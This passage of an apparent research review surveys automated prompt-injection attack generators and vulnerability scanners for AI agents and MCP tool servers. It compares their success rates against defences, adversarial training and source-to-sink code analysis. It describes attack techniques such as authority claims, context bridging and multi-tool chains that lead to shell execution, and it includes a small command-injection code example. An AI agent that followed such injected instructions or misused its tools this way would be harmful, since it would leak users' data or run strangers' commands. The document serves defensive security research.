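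AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a simpler black-box generator inspired by it, without the scoring, the tree search or the varied collection of starting templates. The 33-point gain is over this simpler program, and the original AgentVigil might have narrowed the gap. The ablation also covers only GPT-4.1, the model on which VeriGrey gained most. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two components together added 10.6 points, less than the feedback alone appeared to contribute on GPT-4.1.

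*T-MAP* (2026) provides separate evidence that tool traces can help. T-MAP generates attacks in the form of direct requests to an agent, as a malicious user would write them, and a language model judges the results. T-MAP also builds a graph of tool calls that records how often each transition from one tool to another succeeded or failed, and why. It uses the graph to steer the attacker model towards transitions that have worked, whereas VeriGrey rewards new transitions. Against agents running GPT-5-mini with five sets of tools, including Gmail and Slack, removing the graph cut the share of fully successful attacks from 58.4% to 45.7%. The share that ended in tool errors rose from 11.0% to 20.1%, so the graph apparently helped by steering attacks away from calls that would fail.

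T-MAP's baselines show that access to traces isn't enough by itself. One baseline revised each prompt using that prompt's tool trace and a judge's analysis of the failure, and fully succeeded in 15.6% of cases. Another did better, succeeding in 32.5%, by adapting successful prompts to new goals without analysing any traces. T-MAP, which both analysed traces and reused successful prompts, reached 57.8%.

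Feedback may also matter less as the models that write the attacks improve. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) found a similar effect in ordinary fuzzing. An AI coding agent read the source code of seven Java libraries and wrote programs to generate test inputs for them. Coverage guidance significantly improved the results of generators written by people, but it typically added less than 3% to the coverage of the AI-written ones, which was not statistically significant. The AI had already built much of the necessary knowledge into the inputs. A strong attacker model might likewise guess which tool calls an injection needs before seeing a trace, though an agent's response to an injection is harder to predict than a library's response to a file.

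### Results with defences in place

Zhang and colleagues also tested VeriGrey against four defences, using GPT-4.1 and a random third of AgentDojo (31 user tasks). Before the run begins, the tool filter uses a model to select the tools the user's task needs and makes the rest unavailable. The last column shows how often the agent completed the user's task when there was no attack.

| Defence | Black-box generator | VeriGrey | User tasks completed |
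|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Markers around tool outputs | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Injection detector | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Tool filter | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

A developer who tested Prompt Sandwiching with only the black-box generator would have concluded that it blocked more than half of the otherwise successful attacks, but it made almost no difference against VeriGrey. The detector worked better against VeriGrey but stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. The tool filter gave the best combination of security and usefulness. More persuasive wording can't make an agent call a tool that the filter has removed, and VeriGrey's lead shrank to 4.6 points with the filter in place.

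Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with any of these defences in place, so the experiment doesn't show what the traces contributed against them. Context bridging could explain much of the difference under Prompt Sandwiching, since repeating the user's request does little good if the injection is presented as part of that request.

The researchers also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on ten injection tasks with an average of ten runs each. VeriGrey succeeded on nine tasks and the black-box generator on six. In one of the three tasks where only VeriGrey succeeded, the agent twice decided to follow the injection but failed to carry it out. It tried a different command each time, which the tool trace recorded, and eventually one worked.

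Chance also plays a large part with so few runs. With the tool filter on, the scores fell to five and three, but the black-box generator succeeded at one task that it had failed without the filter. The filter is unlikely to have made that attack easier, so this success probably reflects variation between runs.

The paper's other practical test used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can extend with downloadable skills, each made up of code and a description. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious skills from OpenClaw's public registry. In their original form, only one of the ten worked with each of the three models tested. After VeriGrey rewrote the descriptions, using up to 20 agent runs per skill, ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. These results are a good reason to worry about downloadable skills, but they provide little evidence about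 whether tool traces help, because the test included neither a black-box generator nor a version of VeriGrey without feedback.

### Does new behaviour lead to new vulnerabilities?

Coverage-guided fuzzing assumes that a search that reaches more behaviour will find more bugs. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2022) tested this on ordinary software. It compared ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found. Even so, the fuzzer with the best coverage may not be the best at finding bugs. VeriGrey's evaluation counts the injection tasks achieved but not the distinct tool sequences each version reached, so it can't show whether the same correlation holds for agents.

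Researchers haven't settled on what to count, either. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests systems of several cooperating agents for ordinary failures such as endless loops. It reads the system's code, lists the tasks each agent might perform and the orders in which the agents might act, and measures how much of that list the tests have reached. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the agents reached, the handovers between them, and the connections to tools that each agent may or may not use. Both methods can report a percentage because they start with a list of possible behaviours. VeriGrey has no such list, so it can recognise a new sequence but can't estimate how many remain untried.

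VeriGrey's search for unfamiliar behaviour might be most useful for finding harms that nobody thought to list. The AgentDojo and Gemini CLI experiments couldn't show this, because the researchers had fixed the injection tasks in advance. If a test checked only for forwarded mail and an injection made the bookkeeper's agent delete a folder of invoices, VeriGrey would treat the deletion as new behaviour and write more variations of the injection, but it wouldn't report a vulnerability.

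Some weaknesses would not look like new behaviour in the trace. For example, when the agent saves an attachment whose name sends the file to the wrong folder, the trace contains a call to the usual tool with an odd file name as input. The failure happens inside the tool, in code that the wrapper doesn't record.

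## What does reading the tools' source code reveal?

A tester who has a tool's code can look for mistakes like the unchecked attachment name without running the agent. The usual method is source-to-sink analysis, which follows untrusted input (the source) through the code to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation (the sink) without being checked.

### Following a file name through a tool

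Suppose the developer adds a tool that converts saved attachments to PDF. Its only input is a file name, and its code has two lines:

```
command = "convert-to-pdf " + file_name
run_in_shell(command)
```

The first line joins the name of a converter program to the file name. The second passes the result to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Some characters have a special meaning in the shell, so it may treat part of an unusual file name as another command. The supplier who sent the attachment chose its name, so an outsider may be able to run commands on the firm's computer.

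An analysis program would mark `file_name` as a source, because the model may have copied its value from a stranger's email, and `run_in_shell` as a sink, because it is on a list of dangerous operations. The program would then trace the value from `file_name` through `command` to `run_in_shell`, find no check along the way, and report the path. If the tool always converted the same file, no untrusted value could reach the sink, and a good analysis would report nothing.

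A developer could repair the tool like this:

```
path = full_path(INVOICE_FOLDER, file_name)
if path is not inside INVOICE_FOLDER: stop
run_program("convert-to-pdf", [path])
```

The last line starts the converter without a shell and passes the path as a separate value, so special characters are treated as part of the name. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, consider this the strongest of the common repairs, because it leaves no command line to tamper with. The check above that line is for names that point to a file outside the invoice folder. The tool must resolve the full path before checking it, because a harmless-looking name can lead outside the folder through a link.

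An analysis program can recognise common kinds of check but can't always determine whether a check is good enough. When *Agent Audit*, a scanner from 2026, detects a known check, it keeps the finding and only lowers its confidence in that finding. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-page conversion tool that would fetch any address it received, including private ones. The developer added a check on the address, but it later proved insufficient.

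That tool belongs to an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in 2024. Shi and colleagues collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers and classified 81% as source-to-sink flaws. The model has little chance of detecting such flaws because it receives a tool's description but not its code. Of 1,856 tool descriptions, 65% covered only what the tool does, and 7% included a security restriction.

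### AgentFuzz: from a dangerous line to a request

A suspicious path in the source code may not be exploitable, because the agent may never call the tool or may change the value before calling it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, which starts from the code and then runs the agent to confirm each flaw.

AgentFuzz reads an agent application's source code and lists every place where the code calls a dangerous operation. It then works back from each call through the functions that lead to it. The names of these functions usually indicate what the tool is for, so a language model can use them to write a request that should make the agent call the tool. For the PDF converter, this might be a request to convert an invoice.

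AgentFuzz then runs the agent, records which functions ran, and scores the request:

score = 0.5 S + 0.5 / x − P

S is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the intended path. The distance x is the number of steps in the code between the dangerous line and the closest point the run reached. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses a request or path. Because 1/x is at most 1, the model's rating can count for ten times as much as the distance.

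The code also shows why a run stopped before reaching the dangerous operation. Suppose the converter ignores any file whose name lacks "invoice". A generator that sees only the agent's replies might never learn this, but AgentFuzz can read the condition and calculate an input that satisfies it. To confirm a flaw, it sends a harmless test value and checks whether the value reaches the dangerous operation.

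AgentFuzz examined 828 calls to dangerous operations in 20 open-source applications and confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of them. It found only 19 in the same time when Liu and colleagues replaced its code-based requests with standard test prompts. Liu and colleagues could exploit all 34 vulnerabilities, although 14 required getting past the model's instructions or safety training. Developers had often told the model to refuse dangerous requests where a check in the code would have worked.

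### ChainFuzzer: working back through several tools

AgentFuzz tests one request at a time and can miss a flaw that depends on data stored earlier. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for paths that run through several tools. In its main example, a user asks an agent to find a software fix. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program.

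ChainFuzzer reads the tools' schemas and source code. It first looks for tools whose input can influence one of five kinds of dangerous operation: running a command, running program code, sending a network request, querying a database or filling in a template. It found 199 such tools among the 998 in 20 popular open-source applications.

ChainFuzzer works backwards from each of these tools to find others that could supply its input. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, as when a search tool returns a web address and a download tool takes one. It links them indirectly if one can store data, for example in a file or a database, that the other later reads. These rules produce many combinations that no sensible task would use, so a language model removes them. This left 2,388 candidate chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 by hand and found every link correct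 in 183 of them (91.5%).

The next stage tests whether the agent can follow each chain. A language model writes a request that spells out the steps, and ChainFuzzer runs the agent and compares the tool trace with the chain. If they differ, the model identifies the cause, such as the agent needing a file that did not exist yet, passing the wrong value to a tool, or stopping to ask for confirmation. It then edits only the part of the request that caused the problem. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row, which happened for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains.

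Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of revising the request on the 200 chains they had checked, with ten runs for each chain. The agent followed the intended chain in 27.05% of runs with the first version of the request and in 95.45% with the revised version. VeriGrey uses traces to detect unfamiliar behaviour, whereas ChainFuzzer identifies the intended calls from the source code and can use the trace to find where the agent departed from them.

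ChainFuzzer then inserts a test value at the start of the chain and monitors what happens at the dangerous operation. A later stage handles refusals by the model. ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed several tools. When Wu and colleagues removed the stage that revises requests using traces, the total fell to 96.

The 95.45% shows that an agent can follow these paths when a request leads it through them, but not how often ordinary requests would do so. Even the first versions, which succeeded in 27.05% of runs, spelled out the steps. In 225 of the 365 cases, the test value also came from the user, as it would if a malicious user attacked an agent on someone else's server. In the other 140, it came from outside content such as a web page. Those cases are closer to the bookkeeper's situation, but a stranger who plants text on a web page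 can't also write the user's request.

The count of 365 may also overstate the number of separate flaws. Only 199 tools contained a reachable dangerous operation, so many of the findings must end at the same tool as another finding. If three chains lead to the PDF converter, they may count as three vulnerabilities even though one repair would fix them all.

The total can't be compared with AgentFuzz's 34 either. The two studies share thirteen applications but differ in versions, types of path and counting methods, and Wu and colleagues did not run AgentFuzz on their set.

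### When does a flaw really need several tools?

The last tool in each of ChainFuzzer's chains passes its input to a dangerous operation. That tool may have a bug, as the PDF converter does, or its job may be to run code. Either way, the chain mainly shows how a stranger's text reaches it. An attacker who could call the last tool directly might not need the others.

In other combinations, the flaw is harder to attribute to one tool. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects commands on a forbidden list but doesn't check the contents of a file that a command runs, so a forbidden operation can get through in a file that the first tool wrote. The agent connects the two tools when it decides what to do next. Neither tool's code calls the other, so an ordinary map of function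 calls doesn't show the connection.

Zha and colleagues built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, that uses a language model to judge whether each tool's output or effects could feed into each of the other tools on the same server. In a sample of 100 servers, it reported 20 vulnerabilities that involved several tools, and the researchers reproduced 19. When they ran only the last tool from the same starting state, the harmful effect did not occur in any of the 19 cases, which is good evidence that it depended on the combination of tools. Wu and colleagues report no such control for ChainFuzzer, so some of their 302 findings might not need the whole chain of tools.

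The two studies also differ widely in how common these flaws appear. Combinations made up 83% of ChainFuzzer's confirmed findings but only 15% of SCAN-MCP's (19 of 124). One reason may be that ChainFuzzer's applications had about 50 tools each, while the servers in SCAN-MCP's sample averaged fewer than eight. Another may be that ChainFuzzer can count several routes to one tool separately.

### VIPER-MCP: scanning tens of thousands of servers

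VIPER-MCP applies AgentFuzz's approach to MCP servers. It searches Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code for untrusted input that reaches a command line, a network request or a file path. A first pass finds routes along which input reaches one of these without a recognised check. A second pass identifies which tool contains each route, since a line number alone doesn't show which tool the agent should call.

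VIPER-MCP then writes requests and runs an agent on a copy of the server that records calls to dangerous operations. It scores each request on whether the agent chose the right tool and on how far the test value travelled towards the dangerous operation. It rewrites the whole request if the agent chose the wrong tool, but changes only the test value if that value stopped before reaching the operation. In its largest study, a finding counted only if the operation had a visible effect.

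Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also compared the scanner VIPER-MCP with two others on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of flaws.

| Scanner | What it mainly uses | Vulnerable servers found | False alarms on the other servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Source code and test runs | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
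| MCPSafetyScanner | Test runs | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | Tool descriptions and server data | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

Code access probably explains much of the difference, but the test favours VIPER-MCP because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 known flaws. If it found all 67 again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16% for that group compared with the reported 7.7% overall. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP has no rules for, such as database injection.

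The 106 vulnerabilities seem few beside SCAN-MCP's 124 in only 100 servers, partly because the studies define a vulnerability differently. VIPER-MCP covers three kinds of flaw and excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands. SCAN-MCP covers more kinds, and its published examples include a tool that runs any command it receives. VIPER-MCP also can't confirm a flaw if the server won't start in a test environment. Neither figure is an estimate of how many MCP servers are unsafe.

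### What each kind of search can miss

A tester who relies on responses to search for attacks may try the wrong tool, never satisfy a condition buried in the code, or mistake the agent's behaviour for a check in the tool. Sun and colleagues found that agents often corrected odd values before passing them on, for example by replacing an unusual project number with a normal one. A tester who saw only the harmless result might conclude that the tool had rejected the odd value, although its code had no check. Another agent, or a newer model in the same agent, might pass the value on unchanged.

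Reading the code is much less useful when a tool works as intended. If a planted message gets the bookkeeper's agent to forward bank correspondence, the email tool's code has no bug to find. Whether an email is legitimate depends on what the bookkeeper asked for, which isn't in the tool's code. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes the same risk whenever an agent reads private data with one tool and sends it out with another. An analysis could warn about every such pair of tools, but almost any mailbox agent has one. A generator that runs the agent and checks where the email went can find the problem without reading code.

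Some cases are harder to classify. Zha and colleagues found that a browser tool could open an attacker's page, click its upload button and send it a private file from the user's computer. Opening pages, clicking and uploading are all normal browser functions. The developer first told the researchers the problem was out of scope, but fixed it about two weeks later by changing how the tool handles uploads.

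The code also doesn't show how a live server is set up. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers over the internet without relying on their code and reported 68 vulnerabilities. About 92% of the servers did not use OAuth, the protocol's optional system for controlling access. The running version may also differ from the published code, and servers come and go quickly. In one comparison, 42% of them had disappeared within three days.

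### False alarms

Code analysis without test runs can produce far more warnings than a developer has time to check. An earlier scanner, LLMSmith, reported 342 suspicious paths in the applications used to test AgentFuzz, but only 10 were real vulnerabilities. Some of the others involved values that users couldn't control, and some had checks that LLMSmith did not detect. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), static analysis flagged 2,818 of 4,292 MCP servers (66%) for potential vulnerabilities, which is too many for the warnings to be much use to a developer until someone confirms them.

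Zha and colleagues compared several scanners on their 100 servers and tried to reproduce every report by hand.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which uses fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| A language model reading the code alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| SCAN-MCP without its filters | 519 | 168 | 32% |

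The filters remove reports that lack enough support in the code. They cut unconfirmed reports from 351 to 26 but also removed 44 real vulnerabilities. A small team might accept that tradeoff, while a bank with many analysts might prefer the longer list.

An unconfirmed report can still be correct. Some of SCAN-MCP's unconfirmed reports involved a service or password that the researchers did not have. Confirmation by an automated agent also depends on the models involved. When Sun and colleagues tried different models in VIPER-MCP on the same 130 vulnerable servers, it confirmed between 0 and 88 of them. The lowest results came from a model that mostly refused to write the tests.

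### Tools whose code is not available

Many agents use tools that run on another company's computers. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16%) offered a remote connection but no public code or software package. Studies of source code must exclude these servers, so their results may not apply to commercial services.

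The tool descriptions can still be useful. The same researchers built a scanner that reads only tool names, descriptions and input formats, and looks for tools that could bring a stranger's instructions into the model's context. For example, a tool that fetches web pages could do this even if its code is perfect. Human testers had confirmed 95 of 177 tools as vulnerable, and the scanner identified 94 of those 95. A scanner that flagged every tool would have found all 95, so this result means little without the rate of false alarms. "Vulnerable" here means that a stranger's text can reach the model in a usable form, whether or not the model would obey it.

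A tool's description reveals little about bugs in its code. The PDF converter's description, for example, would be the same before and after the repair. This may be why Cisco's scanner found so few of the vulnerable servers in Sun and colleagues' comparison. A developer who depends on a remote tool can ask its owner for the code or for permission to test the tool. Without either, the developer can only limit which data the agent sends to the tool and what the agent may do with the results.

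### How many flaws did these studies miss?

No study reliably measured how many real flaws its method missed. Wu and colleagues checked whether the chains ChainFuzzer found were real, but not how many real chains it missed. Zha and colleagues say they could not measure the overall share of flaws that SCAN-MCP found, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these servers. Public records are far from complete. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 vulnerability records and ended up with 24 that the researchers could validate as MCP vulnerabilities.

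Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring how many vulnerabilities a testing method misses. AgentFuzz found 97% of the vulnerabilities on their list, but it had discovered 34 of the 35 itself, so that figure doesn't measure how many it misses. They also read the code around 83 randomly chosen dangerous calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged, and found one real vulnerability. At that rate, the roughly 794 unflagged calls would contain about 10, and AgentFuzz would have found about three-quarters of the total. But because the sample contained only one vulnerability, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 50.

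The small overlap between scanners also suggests that each one misses a lot. In Zha and colleagues' comparison, the language model working alone found 58 confirmed flaws that involved a single tool and SCAN-MCP found 105, but they had only 14 in common.

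## Do more successful attacks mean more vulnerabilities found?

A developer can often tell whether two findings in a tool's code are the same vulnerability by checking whether one repair removes both. Successful injections are harder to sort. Suppose a generator tests the bookkeeper's agent on 20 scenarios and writes 300 emails that work. Every email uses one of two techniques. It either claims the authority of someone the agent should obey or presents the attacker's task as part of the bookkeeper's task. The table shows how much the tester's total depends on what she counts.

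| What the tester counts | Total | What the total is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Successful texts | 300 | Knowing how many training examples there are |
| Broken scenarios | 12 of 20 | Estimating how often the agent fails this test |
| Attack techniques | 2 | Deciding what the model must learn to resist |
| Combinations of consequence, method and environment | 5 | Deciding which actions and data sources to restrict |
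| Faulty paths in code | 1 | Deciding what to repair |

The faulty path is in the PDF converter. Forty of the emails work by getting the agent to pass the converter a harmful file name. A single repair would stop all 40 but none of the other 260. Published totals also differ in what they count. ChainFuzzer, for example, reports the number of routes through tools, not the number of repairs they would need.

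### More successes, but not a safer agent

Developers often save the injections that work and train the agent to resist them. In the opening experiment of their November 2026 paper on PIPETTE, He and colleagues tested whether an attacker with more successes provides better training material. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, on 560 scenarios from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the scenarios at least once and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

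The researchers then trained agents on each collection, using two models and two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the agent to take the same actions with an injection present as it took without one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three attacks not used in the training: TAP, the genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, and ChatInject, a static attack that imitates the markers between parts of a conversation. The table gives the ASR of whichever attack did best. The last column is for agents trained on the attacks that PIPETTE collected.

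| Agent's model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four setups, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. But the test had 40 scenarios, so each one changes the hijack rate by 2.5 percentage points. The largest gap is 19 scenarios against 11, and the other three are one or two scenarios each. The test was also deliberately hard, because He and colleagues chose scenarios in which a static attack had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B.

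The largest gap may have another cause. Without an attack, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks completed 60.82% of user tasks, while the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 54.64%. An agent that completes fewer tasks also gives an attacker fewer chances. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that more successful attacks make better training material, but it doesn't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse than RL-Hammer's.

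He and colleagues explain the result by mode collapse, a trained generator's tendency to repeat a few attacks that work. A successful attack earns the same reward whether its technique is new or old, so the generator can apply one technique to hundreds of tasks. The agent then sees thousands of examples of that technique and few of any other.

An earlier paper from the same group supports this explanation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that generating more attack strings need not widen what the agent learns. In that group's experiment, as reported in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), adding generated attacks that clustered on two templates to an agent's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

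### Different wording is not a different technique

RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to keep attacks varied, but these apply only to the text. RL-Hammer tested a reward for injections that shared few words with each other, or whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were far apart. The attacker earned this reward by changing capitalization, rewording sentences and adding irrelevant text, without changing its technique. PISmith's bonus for variety also depends only on word choice.

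An attacker may not need such tricks. An email about a bank transfer and one about a calendar entry can use the same technique but share few words, largely because the names, addresses and account numbers differ. An attacker can therefore earn a reward for varied text just by changing the topic.

PIPETTE tries to remove the subject before it measures variety. After each success, a language model describes how the injection redirected the agent, leaving out the particular task. PIPETTE converts the description into an embedding x and approximates it as a mixture of 32 recurring components:

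x ≈ γ_1 d_1 + γ_2 d_2 + … + γ_32 d_32

Each d is a component learned from earlier successes, and most of the weights γ are zero, so a few components have to account for each description. The 32 components form a dictionary of known techniques. Another language model then reads the most relevant entries and grades how completely they explain the new injection. PIPETTE converts the grade to a number E between 0 and 1 and adds a reward for new techniques:

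r = success × (1 − E)

The extra reward for a working injection is 0.1 if the dictionary explains it almost completely (E = 0.9), and 0.8 if E is 0.2. A failed injection gets no reward, however strange it is, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, which reduces the reward for a technique once it is familiar. It also keeps the old entries so that the attacker can't return to a technique after the dictionary has dropped it and be rewarded as if it were new.

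He et al. used the same grade to look for mode collapse. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successful attacks as training went on, and measured how well these explained ChatInject's attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B and 0.35 with Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped improving or fell early in training, while PIPETTE's score later reached about 0.60 with Qwen3-4B and 0.77 with Llama-8B.

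This fits the explanation, but the measure favours PIPETTE, whose attacker trained on a reward that used the same kind of grade. The researchers also didn't check the grading model against human judgments.

Training on PIPETTE's attacks produced the most resistant agent in all four setups, as the table above shows. These results don't show whether the variety or the number of attacks matters more, because PIPETTE also broke the most training scenarios and collected the most successful injections. A cleaner test would train agents on equally large collections of successful injections that differed only in the number of techniques.

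### How the hardened agents did

The complete PIPETTE system also changes how the agent trains. It teaches the agent to look for instructions in each tool output and to check that every planned tool call serves the user's task. It gives feedback on individual tokens, so the agent learns which parts of its reasoning followed the injection.

The next table compares the finished agents with undefended ones and with two other training-based defences, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. The static figures are averages over five attacks on 420 AgentDojo scenarios. TAP and the genetic search are iterative-adaptive attacks, which could make about 250 attempts at each of the 40 hard scenarios.

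| Model | Defence | Static attacks | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 13.48% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.71% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 47.29% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
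| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good under static attacks, but the genetic search broke 12 of the 40 scenarios with SecOPD and 2 with PIPETTE. The agent still completed 92.78% of user tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 93.81% before the training.

These searches were fairly weak. A small model with four billion parameters wrote the attacks, and it received no instructions about PIPETTE, so the attacks were iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive. He and colleagues also trained the attacker only against the original agent and did not train another against the hardened agent, which might have weaknesses the original lacked.

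### Breaking more scenarios with fewer techniques

PIPETTE learns its dictionary from its own attacks, so two generators would produce different dictionaries, and their counts couldn't be compared. AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis also published in November 2026, instead uses a fixed list called PIAtlas, from the same researchers' *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026). PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the instruction, regardless of what it asks for. Its six classes, which include obfuscation, social engineering and fictional framing, contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms.

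For each scenario, AutoPI's widest search first tries AgentDojo's static attack. An attacker model then writes one injection for every form on the list (132 in the version used) and rewrites each failed one up to three times, using a judge model's diagnosis of the failure. The search stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. A narrower version skips the list and rewrites the static attack up to 600 times. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques with at least one success anywhere in the benchmark.

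The strongest rival was the attacker from Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Climbing the Hill*. It is meant for recent models that PISmith and RL-Hammer never attack successfully, which leaves them no successes to learn from. Climbing the Hill trains one attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, chosen so that the attacker already succeeds occasionally against the next model before training on it. Two of these models are GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Training PISmith on either one from the start produced no successes on AgentDyn. An attacker trained on GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra reached an ASR@10 of 93.8% against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

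The intermediate steps matter a great deal, since ASR@10 against Terra was 1.6% without the stage on Luna. The finished attacker also broke 47.3% of scenarios within ten attempts on GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained against, so it transferred much better than most of RL-Hammer's attackers. But Yin and colleagues trained it only for success, and their main results don't show how many techniques it used.

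Damianakis and Psounis report that count. The table shows their results on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent's model. The scenario figures come from runs with budgets set by computing cost. The coverage figures for the rival methods come from longer runs, which gave those methods more chances to produce a new technique.

| Generator | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's static attack | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |
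| AutoPI, widest search | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the static attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's widest search but covered only 21 techniques, ten fewer. Its successful attacks were less varied than that count suggests, because a technique counts even if it appears in only one success. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. Making the agent resist such claims might block most of these injections, though nobody has tested this.

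Comparing the two versions of AutoPI shows the same thing and leaves fewer other explanations, because both use the same attacker model and judge. With 529 attempts per scenario, the version that rewrites the static attack broke 67.0% of the scenarios, and the version that searches widely broke 42.9%. The static attack was already a good starting point, so small changes to it often worked but rarely led to a new technique.

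The widest search didn't find every successful technique either, since three worked only for the rival generators. Some techniques may also show no success because the search never tried them, as it stopped at the first successful attack in each scenario and left most kinds of obfuscation until late. To learn which techniques an agent resists, a tester would have to continue the search after its first success.

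### Scoring a search by its own list

AutoPI generates its attacks from PIAtlas, which also defines AutoPI's score. A generator that works through a list will do well when the tester counts items on that list, even if some of the distinctions between items make no difference to the agent. Damianakis and Psounis recognise this circularity and report several checks.

They counted the techniques identified in AutoPI's successful texts, rather than the techniques it was meant to use. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text three times without seeing which generator had produced it or which technique was intended. A technique normally counted if two of the three labels agreed. The labels matched the intended technique in only 78% of the successes from AutoPI's sweep, so they did not simply repeat the intended techniques.

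A generator with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so they also compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes from each generator, AutoPI's widest search covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. This reduced AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5. The lead was wider, 26.0 to 20.8, in scenarios that the static attack had not broken.

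The most independent check, which doesn't use PIAtlas, replaces the details of the attacker's goal with placeholders and then measures how far apart the texts are in embedding space. Over all scenarios, AutoPI and PIMiner scored about equal with one embedding model, and PIMiner scored higher with another. AutoPI led with both models only when the researchers excluded scenarios that the static attack had broken. Embedding distance is a poor measure of technique, as RL-Hammer's results show, so these mixed results don't prove that AutoPI's coverage isn't real.

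On IPI Arena, which has only 41 scenarios, the ranking reversed. With eight successes from each generator, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's widest search covered 8.8. PIMiner writes long injections that combine about five techniques each, while AutoPI's are short and usually contain one or two. The count includes every technique in a successful injection, even if the agent responded to only one of them.

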